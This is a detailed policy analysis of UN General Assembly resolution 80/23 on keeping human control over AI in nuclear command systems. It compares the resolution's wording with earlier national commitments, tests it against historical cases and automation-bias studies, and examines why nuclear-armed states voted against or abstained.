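In the first paragraph of the preamble, the UN General Assembly reaffirms that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons is an absolute guarantee against their use. It then recalls a paragraph from the final document of its 1978 special session on disarmament that calls on "all States" to consider proposals for preventing nuclear war. Governments adopted that document by consensus, and India and Pakistan were still citing it with approval in October 2025, so few delegations would attack it. The reference also supports non-nuclear states' claim to a say in the matter, which Russia disputed by arguing that states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in such discussions.

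Next, the Assembly acknowledges an urgent need for measures to reduce the risk of nuclear use and affirms that these do not replace disarmament. Japan's annual resolution, in the version adopted the same autumn, describes risk reduction as "neither a substitute nor a prerequisite" for disarmament. Mexico's text leaves out the second point, so it less clearly contradicts a government that wants to postpone disarmament until the risks are lower.

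In the fourth paragraph, the Assembly takes note of the 2024 resolution on military AI and reuses its phrase "systems that support military operations". This places nuclear command within military AI, a subject the Assembly had already taken up, although the 2024 resolution does not mention nuclear command.

The fifth and sixth paragraphs both begin with "concerned", which expresses worry without asking anyone to act. According to the fifth, if AI drives decisions connected with nuclear command, people may lose some of their control and oversight. This makes distortions in the information around a decision more likely, as well as "shortened action and response windows", meaning that officers and leaders have less time to check an alarm before they must act on it. These effects could heighten the risk of "accidental, unintended or unauthorized use". The Assembly gives the decision to launch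 as an example of the most sensitive stages, but does not limit its concern to that stage.

The sponsors did not define these three kinds of use. Accidental use usually results from a technical failure, unintended use from an order that a leader would not have given with correct information, and unauthorized use from someone who lacks the power to give the order. The fifth paragraph does not mention intentional use, which Indonesia had included in its warning to the Secretary-General. Pakistan had argued that better surveillance could make a state falsely confident in a first strike. A leader who orders an attack because software rates it likely to succeed acts intentionally and with full authority, so the paragraph does not cover the danger Pakistan described.

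In the sixth paragraph, the Assembly addresses the reliability of the software. It warns that malfunction, exploitation (an attacker using a weakness), intrusion, and "cognitive and automation biases" could produce "hallucinations" and other flawed or misleading outputs, which could in turn lead to the use of nuclear weapons.

Some of the resolution's wording is loose. A hallucination is usually a fluent but false statement by a language model, whereas the more obvious danger in early warning is a classification error, such as a program mistaking a harmless radar signal for a missile. Automation bias normally means a person's tendency to trust a machine too readily, but the Assembly describes it as affecting "training data and algorithmic design", which shifts attention from the officer who believes the software to the software itself.

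Switzerland abstained on this paragraph for related reasons. It told the committee that the reference to malfunction, exploitation and intrusion seemed to conflate general digital risks with weaknesses specific to AI. It also thought the wording might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

Switzerland's first criticism is fair. An intruder can attack a communications link that contains no AI, and the list omits the poisoning of training data, a danger specific to AI that Mennesson and Harjani discuss. Switzerland's second criticism is less convincing, because the Assembly wrote only that errors "could" have such outcomes. Still, the paragraph does not mention the people who could stop a false output from leading to a launch. In the committee, 94 states voted for the paragraph and 115 for the whole text.

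The preamble ends with the possible benefits of AI. The Assembly takes into account opportunities to use AI to enhance "verification, irreversibility, transparency and accountability for nuclear disarmament", and wants states to explore them fully and promote the research. Verification means checking that a state has dismantled its weapons, and irreversibility means making it hard to rebuild them. The paragraph does not mention possible benefits for nuclear command systems, such as better detection of false alarms or more time for a leader to think.

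Several delegations wanted the resolution to say more about AI's potential benefits. Australia welcomed the paragraph but told the committee that the resolution needed more balance, and it supported any constructive role for AI in reducing nuclear risks. Switzerland thought the text could have better highlighted how AI might help to prevent nuclear war. Acheson, by contrast, complained that the paragraph overlooked the environmental, economic, political and social harm AI does.

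Mexico may have added this paragraph to win support, but no delegate's account confirms it. The paragraph also fits what Mexico had said about "a narrative of the benefits", since its only praise for AI is as an aid to disarmament. The last clause is more of a concession. The Assembly bears in mind that the development of AI applications "related to nuclear weapons" should also contribute to risk reduction, and so assumes that governments will develop them.

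### The two borrowed formulas

The seventh and eighth preambular paragraphs quote promises that nuclear-weapon States had already made. Governments find it harder to reject their own words, and the quotations show that the idea of human control did not originate with states without nuclear weapons. Australia told the committee that it appreciated these paragraphs' support for the existing commitments of China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States.

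The seventh paragraph takes note of an affirmation by China and the United States on 16 November 2024, made at a meeting between Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to ...". They also discussed the need to consider risk more carefully in developing military AI.

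The sponsors made two small changes, neither of which weakens the original. They left out "the need", so the two countries affirm "to" maintain human control, which sounds a little more like a promise and less like a shared opinion. They also placed the affirmation "in the context of" military AI. The two presidents discussed nuclear weapons and military AI together, but the original sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI.

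The seventh paragraph of the preamble ends by "urging other similar explicit declarations", without naming who should make them. Such requests are unusual in a preamble. This one is also narrower than those in the operative paragraphs, because a declaration "similar" to the Chinese–American one need only cover the decision to use nuclear weapons.

According to the eighth paragraph, France and the United Kingdom made a wider commitment to "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The wording comes from *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States was a full co-author, and the three governments referred to "the working paper we submitted" in a ministerial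 statement that the UK government published in August 2022.

The formula is one of the paper's nine items on risk reduction, which the three states introduced as elements that the conference might endorse. The original continues with the words "concerning nuclear weapons employment", which resolution 80/23 omits. Without them, the formula does not specify which sovereign decisions it covers. But the resolution describes the promise as a policy "in this regard", referring back to the preceding paragraph on the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the cut appears to shorten the formula without weakening it.

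The sponsors also turned the 2022 paper's promise into a statement about AI by placing it in a resolution on AI. The paper does not mention AI, and its promise applies to any threat to human control, including older kinds of automation.

They left out another item of the same paper, in which the three governments said they would continue to maintain procedures "allowing leaders sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action". This item bears directly on the concern about shortened response windows, but the resolution's operative paragraphs do not address how long a leader should have to decide.

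It is unclear why the sponsors did not name the United States in the eighth paragraph. They may have wanted to avoid repetition, since they had already named it in the seventh. Another possible reason is the change of administration in Washington. The 2022 promise dates from Biden's presidency, and the Arms Control Association lists no restatement by the Trump administration before May 2026, when the administration's report to the next review conference promised to keep a human "in the loop". The sponsors may instead have had a later French and British statement in mind, since the paragraph gives no date or document. Disagreement among the three allies over the draft is an unlikely explanation, because they delivered a joint explanation of vote in the committee.

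The resolution credits the United States only with the narrower commitment, to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. American policy had gone further in 2022, when the Biden administration promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for the critical actions behind the President's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use.

The sponsors could also have quoted the Blueprint for Action from the 2024 summit on responsible military AI in Seoul, which is specifically about AI. It contains almost the same sentence as the 2022 paper, including the ending on the use of nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom, the United States and Pakistan endorsed the blueprint. It may also be the common source of the near-identical sentences that Chile and South Korea sent to the Secretary-General in 2025.

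In the operative part the sponsors used neither formula. The table compares the wording.

| Text | Human role | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| China and the United States, 2024 | control | the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| France, the United Kingdom and the United States, 2022 | control and involvement | all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| 80/23, operative paragraph 1 | control and oversight | NC3 systems, with or without AI |
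| 80/23, operative paragraph 2 | control and oversight, and no autonomous initiation of decisions on use | NC3 systems that integrate AI |

Replacing "involvement" with "oversight" could matter because a person can oversee an action without taking part in it, by watching and stepping in when necessary. On the other hand, the 2022 promise covers only the actions that each government itself deems "critical", a limit the Assembly did not include.

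### The four operative paragraphs

In operative paragraph 1, the Assembly "demands", using its strongest verb, that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. The demand is not limited to systems that integrate AI, so it applies equally to equipment that runs on fixed rules.

Two features make the demand easier for governments to accept than its verb suggests. The sentence is in the passive voice and does not specify who must maintain control. "Maintained" also implies that human control already exists, so a government can claim that it has always complied, and the paragraph contains no definition or test for disputing that claim. Switzerland criticised this gap, saying that the text did not account for what is specific about ensuring human control in the nuclear field.

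Supporters of the resolution did not all read the demand the same way. Australia welcomed it as a signal about human control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons", although the paragraph covers whole systems. The votes do not show how widely states accept the broader reading, because there was no separate vote on the demand. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia asked for the votes on the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will. States voted separately only on the sixth preambular paragraph and operative paragraph 4.

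Operative paragraph 2 uses a weaker verb, "urges", which makes a firm request, and addresses "those nuclear-weapon States that have not yet done so". The Assembly asks them for national policies and doctrines affirming that command systems that integrate AI will remain subject to human control and oversight and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

The states should "adopt and publish" these policies, so a secret instruction to the armed forces would not be enough. The policies should also be "operationalizing" the principle, which means that a government would have to go beyond a declaration and turn the principle into procedures, for instance by specifying who can override a system and when. But the phrase "that have not yet done so" leaves each government to judge whether its existing statements suffice. France and the United Kingdom could point to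 the promise that the Assembly quotes in the preamble.

In the paragraph's final and softest request, the Assembly urges the same states to "voluntarily inform relevant forums" about their measures, "without prejudice to national security". The word "voluntarily" leaves the choice to governments, though a resolution of this kind could not compel them anyway. The national security clause allows them to withhold whatever they consider sensitive, which in nuclear command could be nearly everything. The resolution does not name the forums or set a date for informing them.

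Grammatically, both qualifications apply only to informing the forums. The request to adopt and publish a policy has no exception for national security, so a government that relied on that qualification to publish nothing would be misreading the sentence.

Reservations about security are common in nuclear resolutions. In Japan's text from the same session, the Assembly asks for data on nuclear arsenals "without prejudice to their national security". It also calls for "frequent and detailed reporting" and opportunities to discuss the reports. The word "voluntarily" therefore sets Mexico's resolution apart more than its security reservation does. It is unclear whether either qualification resulted from bargaining, since the published draft already contained both and no delegate described their origin.

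In operative paragraph 3, the Assembly "stresses" an urgent need for "common understandings", confidence-building measures and "other appropriate measures" to ensure human control and oversight. The verb "stresses" adds emphasis but does not ask anyone to act. Confidence-building measures are steps, such as exchanges of information, that reassure other states about a government's intentions. By mentioning common understandings, the Assembly indirectly admits that states do not yet agree on what human control means.

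The Assembly wants this work done within the "respective mandates" of the existing disarmament bodies, treaty meetings and regional forums. In practice, that gives no body a new task. Any forum may take up the subject if its members agree, though in the Conference on Disarmament a single objection can prevent that. Switzerland complained that the text was not concrete enough about how to follow up.

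Resolution 80/23 requests no report and gives no mandate for negotiations. Two other resolutions that autumn called for follow-up work. The one presented by Brazil and Norway established a group of 21 experts, scheduled four two-week sessions between 2027 and 2029, and requested a report. The year's broader resolution on military AI provided for three days of exchanges among states in 2026 and a summary by the UN's disarmament office.

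The resolution also does not ban AI in nuclear command. Acheson, who urged all states to support the text, noted that its language does not necessarily rule out such integration. Operative paragraph 1 supports this reading, because it demands control over systems "that integrate artificial intelligence technology", which implies that such systems may exist. This leaves open which particular uses of AI the wording would still exclude.

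In operative paragraph 4 the Assembly "decides" to put the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, as a sub-item under "General and complete disarmament". There was no pending report or expert group, so any further progress in the Assembly depended on a government submitting a new draft in 2026. Even this modest step was contentious in the committee, where 101 states voted for the paragraph, 7 voted against it and 43 abstained.

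### Which states operative paragraph 2 addresses

Summaries of operative paragraph 2 often broaden it. Acheson describes it as urging the "nuclear-armed states" to adopt policies, and Klare as calling on "the nuclear-armed states to take immediate steps". The paragraph itself refers to "nuclear-weapon States" and does not contain the word "immediate".

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the term "nuclear-weapon States" excludes India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, but resolution 80/23 does not define the term or name the treaty. India and North Korea could therefore argue that the paragraph covers them, as both already use the label for themselves. On 30 October, at the meeting where Mexico presented its draft, India called itself "a responsible nuclear weapons state". North Korea told the same meeting that its constitution now establishes its status as a nuclear-weapon State, according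 to UN Transcripts.

Two other resolutions from that session are evidence against this reading. In Japan's resolution, the Assembly confirmed that North Korea "cannot and will never be recognized as a nuclear-weapon State". In the New Agenda Coalition's resolution, it voted 141 to 3 to keep a paragraph calling on India, Israel and Pakistan to join the treaty, which they could do only as states without nuclear weapons. The Assembly is therefore unlikely to have meant the treaty's own term to include these four countries. A government that invoked operative paragraph 2 against North Korea would also be granting it a status that most states refuse to recognize.

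Neutral terms were available. Indonesia had used "nuclear-armed States" in writing to the Secretary-General, and the 2022 working paper uses "States possessing nuclear weapons", which does not imply recognition. Either term would have covered all nine States, but Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly publish a doctrine on how it commands them. No draft or delegate's account shows whether the sponsors considered a wider term.

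The demand for human control in operative paragraph 1 thus applies to the four states outside the treaty's definition, and they can take part in the discussions that operative paragraph 3 encourages. But the Assembly did not ask them to publish a policy or to rule out systems that initiate a decision on nuclear use. This gap is significant for India and Pakistan because they are neighbours with little time to assess an alarm.

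## What the 2025 wording would allow and forbid

The three formulas for human control in resolution 80/23 differ in scope, so the same machine can meet one and fail another. The Chinese–American formula covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The French–British formula covers every action critical to informing and executing that decision, and the Assembly's own covers all of nuclear command, control and communications.

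Governments have published little about how they would apply these words. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that states had not fully explained which actions count as "critical", and that each country understands human control differently. The verdicts in the table are therefore inferences from the wording, and a government could dispute several of them.

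| System | China–US: the decision | France–UK: critical actions | 80/23: NC3 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that alerts a duty officer | Allows it; does not cover warning | Allows it if the officer helps judge the alarm | Allows it if people supervise the software and can overrule it |
| Tool that ranks options for a leader | Allows it, even if the leader just takes the top option | Allows it if people help prepare the options | Allows it if people supervise it; may not cover a tool outside NC3 |
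| Software that reroutes messages | Allows it; does not cover communications | Unclear; depends on whether each routing choice is "critical" | Allows it if people monitor it and can take over |
| Perimeter, with a crew that launches | Probably allows it | Probably allows it | Probably allows it; doubtful if AI triggers the handover |
| Perimeter, without a crew | Forbids it, unless switching it on counts as the decision | Forbids it | Forbids it |
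| Safeguard that can only block a launch | Allows it if a human can release the block | Allows it if a human can release the block | Allows it if a human can release the block |

### Warning and advice

In September 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system, Oko, reported American missiles that did not exist. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. An officer using a modern classifier would be in much the same position, although Oko did not learn from data.

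The French–British formula applies to this case because an alarm informs the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the Chinese–American one does not, because a duty officer does not make that decision. A system that sent its alarms straight to the leadership while an officer only watched would probably not meet the requirement of "involvement". It might be allowed under 80/23 if the officer could stop it and somebody was responsible for testing the software.

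All three formulas work less well when the classifier misses an attack, because the officer has no alarm to judge and there is no "action" in which a human could be involved. The Assembly's wording is the most useful in this case, since oversight of a whole system can include having someone check the sensor data that the software has filtered out.

The power to overrule a machine does not guarantee a better result. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite the US cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

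The formulas differ most over tools that rank options. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, warns that leaders with little time could receive a list of countermoves devised by algorithms. A leader who picks the top option satisfies the Chinese–American formula, even if the facts, the options and their ranking all came from a machine.

Under the French–British formula, people would also have to take part in preparing the menu of options, for example by writing them and leaving only the sorting to software. This could matter a good deal if the software were a language model, because Su and colleagues report that several studies and war games have found that such models can contribute to escalation.

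The Assembly's formula is wider than the French–British one in most respects, but it may be narrower in where it applies. It covers NC3 systems, whereas the French–British formula covers actions that inform a decision, wherever they take place. The difference could be large. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, points to a "staggering number" of networks and sensors outside NC3 that feed into it or could do so. For example, an intelligence agency might use a language model to summarise reports for a purpose unrelated to nuclear weapons, and the summary might later shape the advice a president receives. The French–British formula could cover that summary, but a government could say that resolution 80/23 does not.

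### Communications, Perimeter and the power to block

Software that reroutes messages around damaged links has to act faster than a person could approve each change. If each change counts as an action critical to executing a decision, the French–British formula would forbid the software, which the two governments almost certainly did not intend. They could answer that the critical action is sending the order, and that the path it takes is a technical detail. The Assembly's word "oversight" fits this case better, because engineers can set the limits in advance, monitor the traffic and take over if something goes wrong. The Chinese–American formula does not cover communications, even though a leader loses some control when an order arrives late or garbled.

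The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible after an attack had killed its leaders. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman describes how it worked. The leadership could activate it in a crisis. A small crew in a deep bunker then had to check that they had permission from above, that they had lost contact with the leadership, and that sensors had detected nuclear explosions. If all three conditions held, the crew was to launch command rockets, which would broadcast the firing order to the missile forces. Soviet planners considered a version without a crew but rejected it.

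With its crew, Perimeter probably satisfies all three formulas, since humans both activate it and launch, and none of the formulas requires the head of state to decide. The crew has real control if it may refuse to fire. But if its orders are to fire whenever the three conditions hold, it is carrying out a rule much as a computer would, and it is hard to say what its presence adds.

A version without a crew would clearly violate the French–British formula and operative paragraph 1 of 80/23. Under the Chinese–American formula, its defenders would have only a weak argument that the leaders made the decision when they activated the system. The leaders would have set conditions for a launch without knowing whether the sensors would detect those conditions correctly. A 2024 US law, which Kimball cites, is clearer on this point. It states that, as a matter of US policy, AI must not compromise the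 principle of "requiring positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions.

Operative paragraph 2, under which AI should not initiate decisions on nuclear use, would not apply to the original Soviet Perimeter system because it did not use AI in the modern sense. It might apply to a successor in which a trained model judged whether the leaders were dead and, if so, transferred launch authority to the crew. The crew would still decide whether to launch, but the model would have started the process, which "initiate" can reasonably include.

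The same paragraph leaves another gap because the General Assembly asked only for a promise that AI-enabled systems "will not" initiate such decisions. In the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), Patil and Rawat write instead that the systems "will not be capable of" initiating them. Under the Assembly's wording, a state could build the capability, leave it switched off and truthfully affirm the policy until it switched the system on in a crisis.

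Most safeguards that can only block a launch are the easiest cases to judge. Some nuclear weapons already have coded locks that prevent anyone from arming them without the right code. Kimball proposes automated "tripwires" in advanced command systems, which would stop any step towards nuclear use until a human approved it. All three formulas allow both because they enforce human control.

A safeguard that could refuse a leader's valid order could prevent a catastrophe, but a machine would then overrule a human decision and stop its execution. Read literally, all three formulas protect a leader's ability to launch as well as to hold back. Only the clause on initiating decisions treats the two differently, since a system that blocks a launch does not initiate one. Nuclear-armed states would probably insist on this literal reading, because an attacker who could trigger the block would have disarmed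 them.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. This weakens any wording that relies on a human making the final decision, because a person who always agrees with the software adds no independent judgement.

The best recent evidence from a military setting is fairly reassuring. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with ten seconds or less for each. The cadets then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed it in switching to a wrong answer in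 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for the comparison group.

Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that the cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the others 18.2 per cent, even though participants could check the answer by eye.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time. This probably overstates their distrust. The researchers counted anyone who did not switch answers as having rejected the advice, and the number of trials suggests that they included people who had already answered correctly.

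Studies of doctors are less reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones.

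The cadets may have done better because of their training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this. Another trial, reported in NEJM Clinician, gives reason for doubt. After a 20-hour course in AI literacy, 44 physicians worked through fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who were offered advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those offered correct advice.

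People make more of these errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, according to earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite. They also defer more when a result is harder to check, and explanations from the software do not reliably help, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. An early-warning system that has worked for years and reports an attack nobody can confirm in time meets both conditions.

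None of these experiments involved nuclear weapons or a head of government, and leaders may behave differently. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders trust their own judgement too much to follow a machine blindly. On this view, Biden and Xi found it easy to agree on human control because neither would ever have let AI decide on a launch.

This is plausible when a leader knows that a recommendation comes from a machine, but less convincing for the information behind the decision. Shanahan fears that AI will create "false confidence" in leaders' picture of events, and that leaders may not know AI was involved. A self-assured president who distrusts computers could still act on a false report of an attack from a general who had trusted a computer. An officer can at least compare the alarm with other sensors, but the leader usually cannot, and the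 Chinese–American formula protects only the leader's decision.

### Is the wording too vague to verify or to breach?

Analysts of the resolution and of the language it quotes agree that the central terms are undefined. Mennesson and Harjani ask how accountability is possible when states disclose so little. Patil and Rawat call the limits that nuclear-armed states have accepted "loosely defined", and report that non-nuclear states worry that it is hard to verify how far AI has been integrated into nuclear systems. Su and colleagues cite some experts who go further and argue that promises of human control without benchmarks offer little more than an "illusion of safety".

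*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) finds that China's definition of human control remains unclear. China's white paper on arms control in November 2025, a year after the joint affirmation with the United States, returned to an older phrase about human control over "relevant weapon systems", which does not mention nuclear weapons. China has not withdrawn the 2024 affirmation, but outsiders cannot tell whether the change of wording means anything. Without an agreed definition, it would also be hard to show that China had broken its promise.

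Even the scope of the demand is uncertain. In American usage, NC3 includes facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people. In China, the term refers mainly to software and applications for technical command-and-control systems, according to Su and colleagues. Two governments could therefore accept operative paragraph 1 in good faith and apply it to different things.

One reply is that a first resolution does not need to settle definitions. Mennesson and Harjani see 80/23 as a reference point for later talks, in which states could develop norms and confidence-building measures. A non-binding text can serve that purpose, but this is a defence of the process and does not make the wording any less vague.

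A machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own would breach all three formulas on any reasonable reading, and Shanahan considers automated launch authority "relatively easy to proscribe". The wording is vague mainly about cases in which a person is present but may have too little time or information to exercise control. Those cases are more likely than a fully automated launch.

The 2025 wording is harder to defend on verification. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether an officer is free to disregard a program, and a government can change its software overnight. States could still make some commitments more specific. Kimball wants continued physical separation of warning software from launch authority, a ban on AI-assisted selection of nuclear targets, and regular reports to a standing group of experts. An inspector could in principle examine the physical separation,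 although no nuclear-armed state is likely to admit one soon. Without inspection, these rules would define a breach more clearly than the present wording does, but compliance would not be much easier to verify.

### Is it so broad that it covers existing automation?

Operative paragraph 1 is not limited to AI, so it also covers radar processing, message handling and other functions that militaries automated decades ago. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, by Shanahan's count. Many of them could not work if "control" meant that a person had to approve each step.

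Operative paragraph 2 concerns only AI, but under the broad definition of AI in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, it too would cover equipment now in service. A broad rule could also discourage useful software. Patil and Rawat think AI could improve early warning and reduce false alarms, and Shanahan sees clear value and little risk in some uses, such as weapon safety.

However, the resolution allows automation but demands that people keep control of it. Most existing systems could meet that demand if "oversight" means that trained staff monitor the equipment and can intervene. There is also good reason not to limit the demand to AI, since the false alarm of 1983 and the plan for a crewless Perimeter both came from older technology. A rule that covered only trained models would have missed both, and a government could evade it by programming the same launch conditions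 by hand.

The wording's breadth is therefore easier to defend than its vagueness, but the Assembly could demand control over every part of NC3 because it did not specify what control requires. A strict definition, such as human approval of every critical step, would put some existing automation in breach, while one loose enough to allow all of it would barely restrict new AI. Sponsors who wanted more precise wording would probably have to set stricter requirements for launch and warning than for communications and maintenance.

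## The states that voted against, and their reasons

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for resolution 80/23. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. Russia objected to the forum, the timing and the undefined terms. France, speaking also for the United Kingdom and the United States, objected that the text understated the benefits of AI. Israel and North Korea gave no reasons. None of the four governments that gave reasons disputed that humans should control nuclear weapons or criticised the resolution's link to disarmament.

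### The votes and their date

The First Committee adopted the draft, L.56, at its 22nd meeting, on 31 October 2025. The official record of the votes, the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), confirms this, and UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025) includes the chair's announcement of the result that afternoon. Japan's public broadcaster reported the adoption a day later, in NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). Klare dates both of that autumn's military AI resolutions to 6 November, the committee's last day of voting, which may explain the error.

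The table lists votes in favour, votes against and abstentions. The plenary figures for the two paragraphs come from Reaching Critical Will.

| Vote | First Committee, 31 October | Plenary, 1 December |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 |
| Sixth preambular paragraph (unreliable software) | 94–8–47 | 104–7–47 |
| Operative paragraph 4 (return to the subject in 2026) | 101–7–43 | 104–8–44 |

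Eight states voted against the whole text in committee: Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Central African Republic joined them in the plenary. It had not voted on the draft in committee, although it had voted for the New Agenda Coalition's disarmament resolution minutes earlier.

Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic have no nuclear weapons, and Reaching Critical Will lists no explanation of vote from any of them. Argentina spoke after the committee vote, but only about Japan's resolution. On the same afternoon, only Argentina, Israel and the United States had opposed a resolution on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, so Argentina may have been siding with the United States. Burundi also opposed the session's resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI, according to the United Nations press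 release, which suggests that it dislikes such resolutions in general.

The vote only partly fits the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states that the Observer Research Foundation sees as one of the resolution's limits. No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, but neither did 44 states without nuclear weapons: three of the nine that opposed it in the plenary and 41 of those that abstained.

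Governments that accuse each other of endangering the world voted together. In the statement that France read out, the three Western powers accused one nuclear-weapon State of using "dangerous nuclear rhetoric" in support of a war of aggression, an obvious reference to Russia. Yet that same afternoon, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and North Korea were also the only states to vote against a resolution on a meeting about helping victims of nuclear weapons and cleaning up contaminated land. In both cases, states without nuclear weapons were making demands of those that have them.

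In committee, the paragraph on unreliable software was put to a separate vote and received 21 fewer yes votes than the whole text, mostly because 18 fewer states took part. South Korea voted against the paragraph and then abstained on the whole text, while North Korea abstained on the paragraph and then voted against the whole text. Neither government explained why its two votes differed. South Korea spoke on 3 November, but only about the New Agenda Coalition's resolution.

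### Russia: the forum

Russia was the only opponent to give its reasons before the vote. It spoke on 30 October and urged other delegations to vote no, according to UN Transcripts.

Russia regards AI in nuclear command as extremely sensitive and as one part of strategic stability, which broadly means a balance in which no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first. It concluded that states should discuss the subject as part of strategic stability as a whole, and mainly among those that have nuclear weapons. On this view, the Assembly was the wrong body to address the subject and should not have treated it separately.

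Mexico could not reply to this in an explanation of vote because it was a sponsor, and it had introduced the draft before Russia spoke at the same meeting. The sponsors' answers therefore come from that introduction and the resolution.

To justify the choice of forum, the sponsors relied on the 1978 disarmament document recalled in the preamble. Their implied argument was that everyone who would suffer from a nuclear war may discuss how one could start. The draft proposed no new process, so the nuclear powers remained free to talk among themselves.

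Russia's concern about secrecy is reasonable, since no government will describe its command system to the other 192 member states. However, the Assembly asked for published policies, not technical details. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already published a promise on human control without revealing how their systems work.

The nuclear powers have also made little use of Russia's preferred forum. In 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the US State Department, asked China and Russia to match the American, British and French promises. He said such a statement would be welcome among the five nuclear-weapon States, according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. China made its joint affirmation with the United States that November. But in a factsheet reviewed in July 2026, the Arms Control Association still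 reported "no active discussions" among the major nuclear-armed states on how to apply and enforce the principle.

Russia used similar reasoning on 30 October to oppose another draft, on Brazil and Norway's expert group on verifying disarmament. It argued that such work should not come before negotiations on a specific agreement, and said it would not take part in the group or give any weight to its results. Its objection to Mexico's draft was therefore part of a wider resistance to the Assembly working on separate pieces of nuclear policy.

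### Russia: timing and definitions

Russia also called the resolution premature. It said that states have no shared understanding of what artificial intelligence is or what human control means, and that international talks on military AI are still far from tangible results. It argued that any commitment will be speculative and open to different readings until states agree on basic terms by consensus. It concluded that the sponsors were prejudging the outcome of the talks.

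The sponsors wanted to start work on the missing definitions rather than treat them as a reason to wait. In operative paragraph 3 the Assembly stresses the urgent need for "common understandings", and Mexico told the committee that failing to begin would bring greater risks.

The complaint about definitions is the opponents' strongest recorded objection, because 80/23 leaves its central terms undefined. But the complaint carries less weight against operative paragraph 1 than Russia suggested. That paragraph applies with or without AI, so it needs a definition of human control but not of AI. And if states had to reach consensus on the terms before making any commitment, a single government could postpone commitments indefinitely by refusing to agree.

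This argument is also hard to reconcile with the one about the forum. If AI in nuclear command is a matter of strategic stability, the nuclear powers can settle it among themselves at any time, without waiting for the general talks on military AI, which involve a much larger group of states. In a statement to the committee that autumn, Russia confirmed its interest in a "substantive discussion" of military AI and again pointed to the Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons, which is an unlikely place to define human control over nuclear command.

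Russia did not mention who controls its nuclear weapons when it explained its vote. Every other nuclear-armed state that explained its vote on L.56 gave some assurance about the control of its own. The omission does not prove that Russia's policy is different. Earlier in 2025, Russia had written to the Secretary-General that humans always remain responsible for decisions to use force. But that statement was about weapons in general, and the explanation of vote was an obvious occasion to apply it to nuclear weapons.

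### France, the United Kingdom and the United States: the benefits of AI

France delivered the joint explanation on 31 October, after the vote. All three governments also spoke separately about other nuclear drafts, but none added a reason for opposing L.56. On 3 November the United States referred delegations to the joint statement, according to UN Transcripts.

The joint statement, published as France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), covers nine drafts and devotes three sentences to L.56. The three governments give one reason, that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of using AI applications. They assume that a resolution on AI in nuclear command should weigh benefits against risks, and conclude that they could not support one that emphasizes the risks so heavily. They do not name any benefit, but they may have had in mind uses such as filtering out false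 alarms or giving a leader more time.

The sponsors could cite the last preambular paragraph, but the only benefits it mentions are for disarmament. Mexico had also said that the draft came from delegations' proposals, but there is no record of whether the three governments had proposed wording on benefits.

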